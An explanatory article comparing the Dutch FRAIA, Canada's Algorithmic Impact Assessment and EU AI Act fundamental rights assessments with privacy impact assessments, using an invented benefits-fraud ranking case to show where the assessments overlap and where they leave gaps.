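# How the Dutch, Canadian and Council of Europe AI impact assessments relate to privacy impact assessments

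## What a privacy assessment covers and what an AI assessment adds

An impact assessment is a written study of what a planned project may do to people, completed before the project starts, while the results can still change the plan. Public bodies have long written such studies about privacy, called privacy impact assessments (PIAs). The European Union's version is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for high-risk uses of personal data. In recent years governments have added assessments for algorithms and AI systems, covering discrimination, wrong decisions and human control. An agency that uses AI on people's data often has to do both, and much of the content overlaps.

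Three official tools handle the overlap differently. The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) exists alongside the central government's standard DPIA form, the Model DPIA. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a scored questionnaire that federal bodies complete for automated decision systems. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Each tool has to accommodate the privacy assessment, which is older and, in the EU, legally required.

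### What triggers a DPIA and what goes into it

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". Personal data means information about an identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything an organisation does with it, from collection to deletion. The controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, must carry out the DPIA.

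Article 35(3) names three situations in which a DPIA is always necessary:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, recognises further signs of high risk. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft form for controllers, lists several, including scoring and prediction, matching datasets, data about vulnerable people and the use of new technology.

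Article 35(7) of the GDPR sets the minimum contents of a DPIA. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people whose data it uses, and set out measures against those risks. If the controller has a data protection officer, as nearly every public authority must, it has to ask the officer for advice. It must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate". If the DPIA shows a high risk that the planned measures do not reduce, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts. Otherwise the controller can keep the DPIA in-house, since the GDPR does not require publication.

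The EDPB's draft form separates two kinds of threat, which matters for the comparison with AI assessments. In one part, the controller records threats from processing that works as designed. In another, the controller records what could happen when something goes wrong, and must at least consider threats that could lead to illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to it or its disappearance. A controller can therefore record discrimination by a system that runs as planned, but the only threats that every controller must consider by name concern data security. The EDPB (2026) took comments on the form until 9 June 2026. Once the text is final, national regulators are to adopt it as their only template or make their own templates compatible with it.

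Canadian federal bodies do PIAs to comply with the policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for government, while European controllers do DPIAs to comply with binding legislation.

### What an AI assessment adds

In an invented case, a benefits agency pays housing support to 200,000 households and has enough investigators to check 5,000 claims a year for fraud. Caseworkers now pick those claims by hand. The agency wants to buy software that a supplier would train on the results of six years of past checks. The software would score each claim using household, income and address data from the agency's files, matched with tax and population records, and rank the claims from most to least suspicious. Investigators would start at the top of the list and still decide whether anyone had committed fraud, but a claimant under investigation has to hand over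 bank statements and isn't paid until the check is over.

The agency clearly must carry out a DPIA, because it would score people on a large scale and combine datasets, and many of the claimants depend on the money. Its staff start the DPIA with the data, but they start an AI assessment with the ranking and what investigators do with it.

| Part of the assessment | Usual focus of the DPIA | What an AI assessment adds |
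|---|---|---|
| Description | Which records the agency uses, where they come from, who sees them and for how long | How the supplier built the model, what a score means, when investigators see it |
| Purpose and necessity | Whether selecting claims requires tax and address data, or whether less would do | Whether ranking finds more fraud than manual or random selection, and whether to automate the choice at all |
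| Risks | Excessive use, inaccurate records, leaks | Higher scores for some groups, false alarms, investigators who trust the list too much |
| Measures | Access limits, deletion dates, information for claimants | Error tests by group, authority to depart from the ranking, a way to complain, conditions for switching the system off |

Suppose caseworkers used to check single parents more often than other claimants. They will have found more irregularities among single parents, partly because of the extra checks. The supplier trains the model on those results, and single parents rise in the ranking. Investigators then check them even more often, and the next round of training data repeats the pattern. Every record can be accurate, lawfully obtained and secure, so a reviewer who checks only the handling of the data may find nothing wrong. Comparing scores and error rates between groups has a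 good chance of revealing the problem.

The line between the two columns is not a legal boundary, though, and a conscientious agency could put most of the right-hand column into its DPIA. In their 2017 guidelines on DPIAs, EU regulators read "rights and freedoms" as mainly privacy and data protection, but also mention discrimination, liberty and freedom of speech. The draft EDPB form requires the controller to justify the processing with evidence, for example on the alternatives it considered, and to cover the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision.

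### Article 27 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an AI assessment a legal duty for some organisations. Under Article 27, public bodies and private bodies that provide public services must do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include systems for recruitment, law enforcement, migration and access to public benefits. Organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must also do a FRIA. *AI in the public sector*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, gives the example of a public body that has to do a FRIA for software that screens job applicants, although a private employer using the same software does not.

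The Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system is "deployer". In its FRIA the deployer describes:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what happens if the harm occurs, including how to complain

It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. The benefits agency would very probably have to carry out a FRIA. Annex III covers systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and a fraud check is a step towards reducing or reclaiming a payment. A supplier could argue that Annex III does not cover the software because it only sets the order of the investigators' work, but that reading looks weaker.

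Paragraph 4 of Article 27, which the EU has rewritten, governs how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Under the 2024 wording, if a DPIA already met one of the Article's obligations, the FRIA was to "complement" that DPIA. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), replaced this sentence. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the institution in which member state governments sit, no longer uses the word "complement". Under it, the deployer "may" include cross-references to the DPIA, or the relevant parts of it, in the FRIA. A new paragraph 5 also requires the AI Office, the European Commission's AI unit, to develop a questionnaire that allows such reuse.

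The change settles how to reuse a DPIA in a FRIA, which the old wording left open, but it does not let the DPIA replace the whole FRIA. The deployer can reuse material only for obligations that the DPIA already meets. If the benefits agency's DPIA doesn't cover how investigators will oversee the ranking, the agency still has to write that part.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, warns that deployers could simply assert that their DPIA covers everything and skip some or all of the FRIA. The groups accept cross-references where the DPIA covers the same issue, and they look to the AI Office's template to define when it does. That seems right, because the legal condition will have little effect if the questionnaire lets a deployer answer every item by citing a page of the DPIA.

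The Omnibus also postponed the Article 27 duty for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems get more time, and EDRi gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for public authorities. If, in autumn 2027, the benefits agency bought a product already on the market, it might not have to complete a FRIA until August 2030, unless the design changed significantly. It would still have to complete a DPIA before the software processed its first claim.

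A separate proposal, published by the Commission in November 2025, would amend Article 35 of the GDPR. Among other things, it deals with lists of processing that does or does not need a DPIA. EDRi (2026) accepts harmonisation as a legitimate aim but fears that wider exemptions and more reliance on "whitelists" would weaken a preventive safeguard. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament also has a position. That may take a while, as noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament to the GDPR and electronic privacy parts of the package. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 35 applies.

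### Merged, linked and separate assessments

An agency that must do both assessments can merge them, link them or keep them separate. A merged assessment uses one process and one document to meet both sets of requirements. Linked assessments have separate documents, but one triggers the other or reuses its answers. Staff produce separate assessments independently, with at most a reference from one to the other. EU law allows all three. ICTRecht points out that neither assessment has a prescribed form, so a merged document is lawful if it covers everything required by Article 35 of the GDPR and Article 27 of the AI Act.

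Merging the assessments saves work, because both need a description of the same system, and it prevents contradictions. If the supplier adds a data field and the privacy officer updates the DPIA, but the team behind the FRIA does not hear of it, the agency has two conflicting official descriptions of its software. ICTRecht recommends one system description, one map of data subjects and other affected groups, a checklist for whatever either law still requires, a combined risk analysis with a single set of measures, and one coherent record. The firm sells help with such assessments and is developing its own integrated framework, so it has an interest in recommending a merger, but the risk of contradictory documents is real.

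The main worry about merging the two assessments is that privacy questions will crowd out the rest. In *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, written for the law firm AWO while the Act was still under negotiation, Lawrence-Archer (2023) concluded that in practice DPIAs could not be relied on to cover fundamental rights. Some opponents of the FRIA had called it redundant because they believed DPIAs already did this. Lawrence-Archer pointed to the guidance that controllers follow. The French regulator explains risk through events such as illegitimate access to data. The Irish regulator's examples include improper disclosure and storing data for too long, but not discrimination by an algorithm.

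This evidence concerns the instructions for DPIAs, not finished DPIAs, which controllers rarely publish, and Lawrence-Archer concedes that it cannot settle the matter. EDRi likewise holds that the vast majority of controllers concentrate on data security, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since people under time pressure tend to answer the questions on the form, but nobody in this exchange has measured it.

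In the opinion, Lawrence-Archer thought the overlap between the two assessments was "readily resolved" by conducting them together, as the Parliament's draft of the Act required. That draft would also have barred deployers from using a system without a detailed plan to mitigate its risks, and required most of them to involve representatives of the people affected. Article 27 of the final Act contains neither rule, so a FRIA now adds less to a DPIA than Lawrence-Archer assumed.

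Another difficulty is that the two assessments have different triggers. A DPIA is required only where personal data is processed, and some harmful systems use none. Lawrence-Archer imagines police who allocate patrols with anonymised crime statistics and send more officers to neighbourhoods they already police heavily. An agency whose AI assessment is a chapter of its DPIA might never assess such a system. The example applies more to AI assessments in general than to Article 27, because not every such system is in Annex III. Another of the opinion's examples, a railway that raises fares at busy times, is not on that list and would need no FRIA either. Conversely, plenty of high-risk data processing involves no AI.

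The GDPR's controller and the AI Act's deployer will usually be the same organisation, but the knowledge needed for the assessments is spread among different people inside it. At the benefits agency, the data protection officer can judge whether the match with tax records is lawful. An analyst has to test whether the ranking produces more false alarms for single parents, and the head of investigations has to say whether staff will depart from the list in practice. If the agency gives a merged form to the data protection officer alone, that officer will be poorly placed to answer the last two questions.

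## The Dutch tool, from umbrella document to trigger for a DPIA

FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch, is a list of questions for public bodies to discuss before they build, buy or use an algorithm. The law professor Janneke Gerards and three co-authors wrote it at Utrecht University for the Interior Ministry in 2020 and 2021, during the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk model that took nationality into account. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

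It should be clearer whether public bodies have to use FRAIA. In 2022 the House of Representatives adopted a motion asking the government to make FRAIAs compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. In 2023 it asked for the same for all high-risk algorithms in central government, as Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) recount in an evaluation for the ministry. Motions do not bind the government, and the cabinet promised more generally that new high-risk algorithms the government develops must undergo some kind of human rights assessment. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that promise but adds that no organisation has to use FRAIA itself. The August 2026 edition of the *Model DPIA Rijksdienst* tells officials that a FRAIA is advisable whenever they use algorithms and compulsory in some situations, but does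 not specify which. From December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require a FRIA for many of these systems, and FRAIA is one way to do it.

### Version 1 as an umbrella

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the English edition of version 1, describes FRAIA as an "overarching tool" in which other tools "have been logically embedded". In practice, version 1 linked to the other tools by listing related instruments, including the DPIA, at the start of each part and referring to them again in the notes under individual questions. Teams could copy answers from FRAIA into a DPIA, or vice versa.

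The main example in version 1 is the objective. In a DPIA, an organisation has to define why it processes personal data, and in a FRAIA it has to define what the algorithm is for. The two can differ. The benefits agency from the earlier example might use tax records to verify declared incomes, but it wants the ranking so that it can find more fraud with the same number of investigators. The ministry therefore suggested that teams store the answer and reuse it where it fits.

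It also stated that a DPIA "cannot replace the review of the FRAIA", because a DPIA is mainly about personal data and a decision on an algorithm involves much more. Although the FRAIA was described as an umbrella document, it and the DPIA remained two linked assessments, and staff had to work out for themselves which answers matched.

### Version 2, from the problem to the people affected

The ministry published version 2 in February 2026. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the official announcement, calls it simplified and aligned with Article 27. The document shrank from 99 pages to 52, largely because the explanations moved to a separate guide, Gerards, Muis and colleagues' *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026). Version 2 has more numbered questions, 68 compared with 57, but no team has to answer all of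 them.

The new form, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), recommends a group of four to seven people in one room with a moderator. The group needs at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The form suggests two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with time before the last one for the lawyer to do research. An icon marks the questions that correspond to Article 27.

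Part 1 is about why the organisation wants the algorithm. The benefits agency would write that its investigators can check only 5,000 claims a year from 200,000 households and that it wants those checks to find more fraud. It would list the public values that the ranking may serve or harm, check that the AI Act does not prohibit the system, and identify the legal basis. It would also name the person with final responsibility and plan how to stop using the software if the agency no longer wants it.

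Part 2 covers the algorithm and the data. The agency's software learns from past checks, so the team has to say where the training data come from, how reliable they are and whether they represent the people the agency will use the model on. An honest answer would already show that the past checks fell too heavily on single parents. The team then chooses measures of quality, decides what score is good enough, and describes what happens to people when the software is wrong. A few questions on data minimisation, security and access overlap with those in an ordinary DPIA.

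Part 3 covers use, including whether investigators can depart from the ranking, whether they know enough about AI to work with it, how claimants can report that something seems wrong, and whether claimants have any say in the plan. The team also identifies the affected groups and the harm to each. The agency would have to record how a false alarm would harm a household that has no savings and gets no money during the check.

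### The question that triggers the DPIA

Part 4 is the fundamental rights assessment. The team brainstorms about the rights that the algorithm could harm or protect, then narrows the list to those it will realistically affect. Next, the lawyer examines the specific legislation, and the DPIA becomes relevant at this step.

At question 4.2.2 the team establishes whether the algorithm uses personal data and whether a DPIA is compulsory. It can use the pre-scan DPIA, a short threshold test. If a DPIA is compulsory, the team must carry it out using its answers to the earlier FRAIA questions. The benefits agency also needs a DPIA on Dutch grounds, because the national data protection authority's list of processing that requires one includes large-scale processing of personal data to combat fraud. The Model DPIA summarises this list.

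In version 1, answers from either FRAIA or the DPIA could be used in the other. Question 4.2.2 mentions only using FRAIA answers in the DPIA, and makes the DPIA a follow-up to a discussion that has already covered purpose, data and use. A team can still use an existing DPIA, but the form no longer suggests it at this point.

The order of the questions creates a practical problem. Question 4.2.2 is the 56th of 68, but the GDPR requires the DPIA before processing starts, and training a model on old case files is already processing. If an organisation uses a tender to hire a company to process data on its behalf, the Model DPIA requires the DPIA before the tender. At that point the benefits agency has no supplier, so it cannot answer many of the questions in part 2. An outside developer in the pilots that Straatman and colleagues describe complained of a "catch-22", because too much is still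 unclear in the early phase to answer properly. The agency would do better to run the pre-scan on the first day, start the DPIA with what it knows and update both documents once it has chosen a product.

The link from the DPIA back to FRAIA is also weak. Gerards and colleagues suggest recording an action point when the lawyer finds that the software is high-risk AI or that equal treatment law applies, and the team then considers that point in its final decision. They don't suggest this for the DPIA, so a team could finish its FRAIA and give its advice before the DPIA has produced any findings.

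The Model DPIA partly fixes this by requiring officials to complete all the additional instruments before they finalise the DPIA and submit it for a decision. Taken literally, this requirement is circular, because the FRAIA team may need the DPIA to judge whether the use of data is lawful, while the DPIA cannot be finalised until the FRAIA is complete. Staff can solve the problem by drafting both in parallel, but somebody has to tell them to do so. Blijden and colleagues found that organisations did not know whether a fixed order existed, and they asked the ministry to explain how to alternate between the two.

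### Can a DPIA end the rights analysis early?

The remaining questions of part 4 test proportionality. In 4.3 the team rates the interference with a right as light, medium or serious, based on how important the affected aspect of the right is and how much of it the algorithm takes away. In 4.4 the team judges whether the algorithm will achieve its goal well enough to justify that interference. In 4.5 it considers whether a less harmful alternative or an adjustment would do. If the algorithm fails either test, the team has to rethink its plans.

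Many teams will never reach 4.3 to 4.5, which they may skip if specific legislation or case law already settles whether the interference is justified. A hurried agency could argue that the GDPR is specific legislation, that the DPIA shows the agency complies with it, and that the team can therefore move on to the closing decision.

The rule does not allow that shortcut, because Gerards and colleagues drop these questions only to the extent that specific law gives a complete and satisfactory answer. The team must therefore look at each affected right. A good DPIA may settle the matter for data protection, but it leaves open whether the agency may investigate single parents more often than others, unless it also covers that question.

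For the benefits agency, the lawyer would next check whether the ranking makes a direct or indirect distinction that falls under equal treatment legislation. The Dutch General Equal Treatment Act does not list being a single parent as a ground, but it does list sex and civil status, and most single parents are women. Whether the Act covers a public body's choice of whom to investigate is a separate legal question. In the case law, the lawyer would also find the 2020 judgment on SyRI, a system that combined government files to detect fraud. The District Court of The Hague set aside the legislation behind SyRI because the system was too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life. The judgment would help the lawyer assess privacy, but it leaves much of the equality problem unresolved.

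The agency would therefore have to answer questions 4.3 to 4.5 even with a flawless DPIA. It would probably rate the interference as serious, because equal treatment is close to the core of fundamental rights and the household loses its income during the check. It would then need evidence that the ranking finds considerably more fraud than random selection. It would also have to consider alternatives, including leaving household composition out of the model or continuing to pay people until an investigator finds something.

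Teams may still be tempted to take the shortcut. The form also has a looser sentence that lets the team proceed to the closing decision once specific legislation has made the justification clear enough, and the team decides when that is the case. After the pilots, Straatman and colleagues wrote that every part of FRAIA was needed for an acceptable trade-off and "strongly" discouraged skipping entire sections. Straatman and Muis, one of those colleagues, then helped write version 2. The shortcut skips three subsections rather than a whole part, but those subsections contain the main argument.

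Part 5, the closing decision, is a partial safeguard. Every team must list the interests on both sides, advise for or against the algorithm, and set conditions. The responsible official or politician then decides, and must knowingly accept or reject the remaining risks. But the form refers the team back to its earlier answers on severity, effectiveness and necessity. A team that skipped 4.3 to 4.5 won't have those answers, yet must still weigh the interests. A simple remedy would be to require a short written reason for each right for which the team relies on the exemption.

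### Filling in both forms

The ministry has guidance for officials who need both documents, *Gezamenlijk gebruik IAMA en Model DPIA Rijksdienst* (joint use of FRAIA and the Model DPIA). The edition that Blijden and colleagues cite dates from June 2023, so it was written for version 1 of FRAIA. Version 2 has since reordered and renumbered the questions.

The Model DPIA consists of 17 points in four blocks: the facts of the processing, its lawfulness, the risks and the measures. Comparing it with version 2 of FRAIA shows how far answers from one assessment can be reused in the other. The pairing below is not official.

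| Model DPIA | Closest questions in FRAIA version 2 | What the DPIA still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1, proposal | 1.1.1 and 1.1.2, problem and goal | Very little |
| Point 2, personal data | 2.2B.1 and 2.3.1, training and input data | The legal category of each type of data, such as sensitive or criminal |
| Point 5, purposes | 1.1.2, goal | A purpose for each processing operation |
| Point 6, parties | 1.4.1, parties and responsibilities | Who is controller and who is processor |
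| Point 8, locations | None | The countries, and safeguards outside Europe |
| Point 10, retention | None | How long the organisation keeps the data, and why |
| Point 11, legal ground | 1.3.2, legal basis | A ground in the GDPR for each operation |
| Point 14, necessity and proportionality | 2.2B.4 and 4.5.1, data minimisation and alternatives | Whether the intrusion on privacy is proportionate |
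| Point 16, risks | 3.5.2, harm to people and groups | Risks from the handling of the data |

The overlap in the table is large but rarely complete, so staff keep having to write slightly different answers to similar questions, a complaint Blijden and colleagues heard from users. Some staff have to answer a third version when they enter the algorithm in the government's public Algorithm Register. But much of part 3 of FRAIA, such as whether staff may lose their skills, has no obvious place in the 17 points.

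According to the Model DPIA, a DPIA does not replace other instruments, and officials can use the joint guidance to carry out a FRAIA efficiently at the same time. Logius' *risicoanalyse logboek dataverwerkingen* reproduces an almost identical passage from an earlier edition. The 2026 edition adds that the guidance, which is dated three years earlier, "will" become available on the government's intranet. It is therefore unsurprising that several organisations in the study by Blijden and colleagues hardly knew the guidance.

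### What users and evaluators made of it

The ministry first tried out version 1 in pilots, most of them in 2023. Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of government technology specialists, guided 15 FRAIAs at 14 organisations. Seven of the organisations were municipalities, and The Hague took part twice. The standard format was five hours of discussion, usually over two or three days, with groups of three to twenty people. Five hours was ample in many cases but too short in several others.

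Participants, including those who had arrived sceptical, liked the conversations but disliked the paperwork. According to Straatman and colleagues, they found the process slow and hard to schedule, interpreted some questions differently and often could not tell when an answer was good enough. The "vast majority" of organisations considered doing both a FRAIA and a DPIA redundant. The report recommended integrating the two in a future version "in any case".

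This is useful evidence about irritation but weaker evidence about quality, because the organisations had volunteered, nearly all the algorithms already existed, and Muis had co-written the tool being evaluated. The Utrecht supervisors also did not, in principle, have access to the completed forms.

Blijden and colleagues, of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, read completed forms. The ministry invited dozens of organisations, and five supplied a total of ten FRAIAs on version 1 and six privacy assessments. The researchers graded all 570 answers as incomplete, sufficient or complete and interviewed the organisations, but did not check whether the answers were true. Their study, dated 26 February 2026 and later sent to parliament, does not cover version 2, which appeared after they had finished the draft.

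Four of the ten FRAIAs were good. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just keywords. Incomplete answers made up 35 per cent of the answers in the fundamental rights part and 39 per cent in the part on data and algorithms, even though the researchers gave credit for information they found only in the privacy documents. The privacy assessments were all reasonable to excellent, and a thorough one could accompany a hastily completed FRAIA.

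The result is relevant to the fear that privacy will crowd out other rights in a merged assessment. The researchers stress that the sample is far too small to generalise from, but staff in these organisations clearly handled privacy better than other rights, even though the rights analysis had a separate form. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to knowledge. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. Staff could consult privacy guidance from the national authority and the EDPB, but they had little guidance on the wider weighing of rights. The researchers suggest that the Dutch data protection authority and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights help write it.

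They also propose a pre-FRAIA, a short test modelled on the pre-scan DPIA. It would tell an organisation whether it needs the full assessment and how that assessment relates to its DPIA. Participants in the earlier pilots had also wanted such a test, and one suggested adding the questions to the existing pre-scan. This is probably the easiest improvement, and it would also move the decision about the DPIA from question 4.2.2 to the start.

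Blijden and colleagues are more cautious about a full merger than the pilot report. Some of their respondents explicitly favoured it, while others wanted to keep the instruments apart. The researchers recommend studying whether the ministry can develop an integrated assessment from the revised FRAIA and the Model DPIA, starting from the joint guidance. The consultancy Highberg already offers a commercial combination of the two, the *DPIAMA*, which at least indicates demand. An integrated form would save work, but the organisations in the study would still need someone who can judge whether the agency's treatment of single parents is justified.

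## Canada's scored questionnaire and the separate privacy assessment

A Canadian federal department's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) produces a score that determines which safeguards the department must put in place, whereas a Dutch FRAIA ends with written advice. The AIA is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and is binding on departments. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which supports the cabinet committee called the Treasury Board, maintains both the AIA and the directive. PIAs come under a different Treasury Board directive, with their own form and approval process.

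### Which systems need an AIA

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). They need an AIA for any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one, provided they developed or bought it after 1 April 2020 or have significantly changed it since. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system doesn't have to use AI, and even a simple set of rules counts if it replaces or assists human judgement. A system that produces a score or summary for an officer to read before deciding also counts. Software that only applies a criterion from legislation, such as a minimum age, falls outside the directive. So do research systems whose results affect nobody, but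 a pilot with real clients is covered.

If the benefits agency from the earlier example were a Canadian federal department, it would need an AIA. This would apply even if its supplier argued that the software only sets the order of the investigators' work, because the guide lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision and scoring a client as a covered activity.

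The directive does not cover some large users of personal data. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its own founding legislation. National security systems are also exempt, though the Secretariat advises departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

A department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it checks that the answers match the system it built. It must publish the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. After that, it has to review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

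### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated on 28 May 2026. The 2024 edition of the page listed 51 and 34.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Relevant facts in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Many claimants belong to disadvantaged groups |
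| System | 9 | 17 | An outside supplier develops the software |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | The supplier may keep the model secret |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | It concerns housing benefits |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Households go without payments during a check |
| Data | 16 | 55 | The agency matches its files with tax and population records |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whether the agency consults claimants |
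| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Bias tests, audit trails, a way to challenge decisions, a PIA |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

The department's raw impact score is its risk points as a percentage of 169. A score of up to 25 per cent is level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent is level III (high) and above 75 per cent is level IV (very high). If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, 15 per cent comes off the raw score.

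Suppose the benefits agency has a raw score of 54 per cent, or about 91 points, which puts its system at level III. If it earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, its score is reduced to 54 × 0.85 = 45.9 per cent and the system drops to level II. With 61 points, or 79.2 per cent of the maximum, it gets no reduction and the system stays at level III.

The reduction changes the level only for systems in the lower part of a band. In whole percentages, a raw score of 26 to 29 falls from level II to I, one of 51 to 58 from level III to II, and one of 76 to 88 from level IV to III. A system with a raw score of 65 per cent stays at level III however good its mitigation is.

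A weakness of the scoring is that all mitigation points count equally towards the 80 per cent. The agency can miss up to 15 points and still qualify for the reduction. It could therefore keep excellent audit trails and access logs, do little about the extra checks on single parents, and get the same reduction as an agency that had dealt with the problem.

The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that not knowing the answer lowers the raw score. The benefits agency would know least about the algorithm at the start of the design phase, before it had chosen a supplier. The second AIA should correct the score, but by then the agency would have planned its safeguards around the first.

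### What the levels require

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, set these main requirements:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a public description of the system | Same as level III |
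| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | By a human | By a human |
| Explanation | General, published | To the client, with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

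At levels II to IV, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level, the department must get legal advice, test for bias before launch and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

Dropping from level III to level II would free the benefits agency from three requirements. Investigators decide whether anyone has committed fraud at either level, but opening an investigation is also an administrative decision, and a household loses its income when one is opened. Level III requires a person to make that decision, whereas at level II the agency could let the software open the 5,000 investigations by itself. The agency would also no longer need the approval of the head of the department or have to publish a description of how the system works.

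The Secretariat says that implementing the required safeguards "does not alter the impact level", so the agency can't carry out the level III measures and then declare itself level II. Only a new AIA can change the level. Every department has to complete a second AIA before launch, and an agency that scored just inside level III the first time can use it to earn the missing mitigation points. That might be a useful incentive, as long as the measures are real. However, the department scores itself, and the Secretariat asks it only to have documentary evidence ready on request.

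### Where the AIA touches on privacy

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions. Privacy comes up in three main places.

In the data section, the department states whether the system uses personal information and whether it does so in decisions about the people concerned. The department also states whether it has checked that this use is consistent with its existing PIAs or planned changes to them. It lists the relevant personal information banks, which are public descriptions of the personal records an institution holds, and states who will receive the data and how it ensures that the data are accurate.

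In the impact section, the department rates the effect of the decision on people's "equality, dignity, privacy, and autonomy", from little to very high, and explains the rating. One rating covers all four, so if the benefits agency answers "high" because it worries about single parents, the rating does not show the effect on privacy. A rating based on privacy concerns would likewise not show the effect on the other three. Another single rating covers all "rights or freedoms". The Canadian form is much quicker to complete than a FRAIA, in which a Dutch team has to examine each affected right, but it has little room for that kind of analysis outside the explanation boxes.

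In answering the mitigation questions, the department states whether it has done a PIA or updated an existing one. If it has, it gives the PIA's title, scope and date; otherwise it describes any other privacy assessment. During the design phase, it only has to say that it will do the PIA before launch. Other mitigation questions cover privacy by design, safeguards for data sharing and the removal of identifying details.

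Published AIAs show the points next to the answers, as in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that reduces the work of recalculating employment insurance claims. The 2025 list of questions doesn't include point values. However, the benefits agency would lose its reduction because of a missing PIA alone only if the PIA question were worth more than 15 points, which is very unlikely when 37 questions share 67 points. A department that answered "no" would therefore be breaking the privacy rules, but its score would barely change and it could still move down a level.

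Using personal data adds points on the risk side and can lead to a higher level, Kaye reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (World Privacy Forum, August 2024), which draws on interviews with the two officials in charge of the AIA. Data is the area with the most points, almost a third of the total, although many of its questions concern biased training data, security classification or connections to other systems.

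The official instructions link the AIA to the PIA more firmly than the score does. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells project leads to consult their institution's privacy office, which can check whether existing PIAs account for the new system and should review the AIA before publication. Under the Secretariat's scope guide, a department that significantly changes a system should update the AIA and may need to update the PIA too.

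### The PIA rules since October 2024

The Treasury Board replaced its 2010 rules on PIAs with a new standard, an appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Privacy Practices* (2024). In *What to know about the new Canadian government PIA standard*, the privacy consultant Hayden describes the changes as arguably the most significant since the government introduced its PIA policy in 2002.

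An institution must complete a PIA before it starts a programme that uses personal information for an administrative purpose, which means making decisions about the people concerned. It must complete or update one before it substantially modifies such a programme. The modifications listed in the standard include the use of an automated decision system covered by the Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

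That clause is the strongest connection between the two assessments. The benefits agency already runs its housing support programme and presumably has a PIA for it. Once it plans to use a ranking that requires an AIA, it must also update that PIA, and the AIA questionnaire includes a question on whether it has done so. The link is still weak, because one set of rules triggers the other document but neither set tells staff how to reuse the answers. The Canadian rules have no equivalent of the joint guidance that the Dutch ministry wrote for FRAIA and the Model DPIA.

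| | AIA | PIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | A programme that uses personal information to make decisions about people |
| Timing | Start of design, then again before launch | Before the programme or the change begins |
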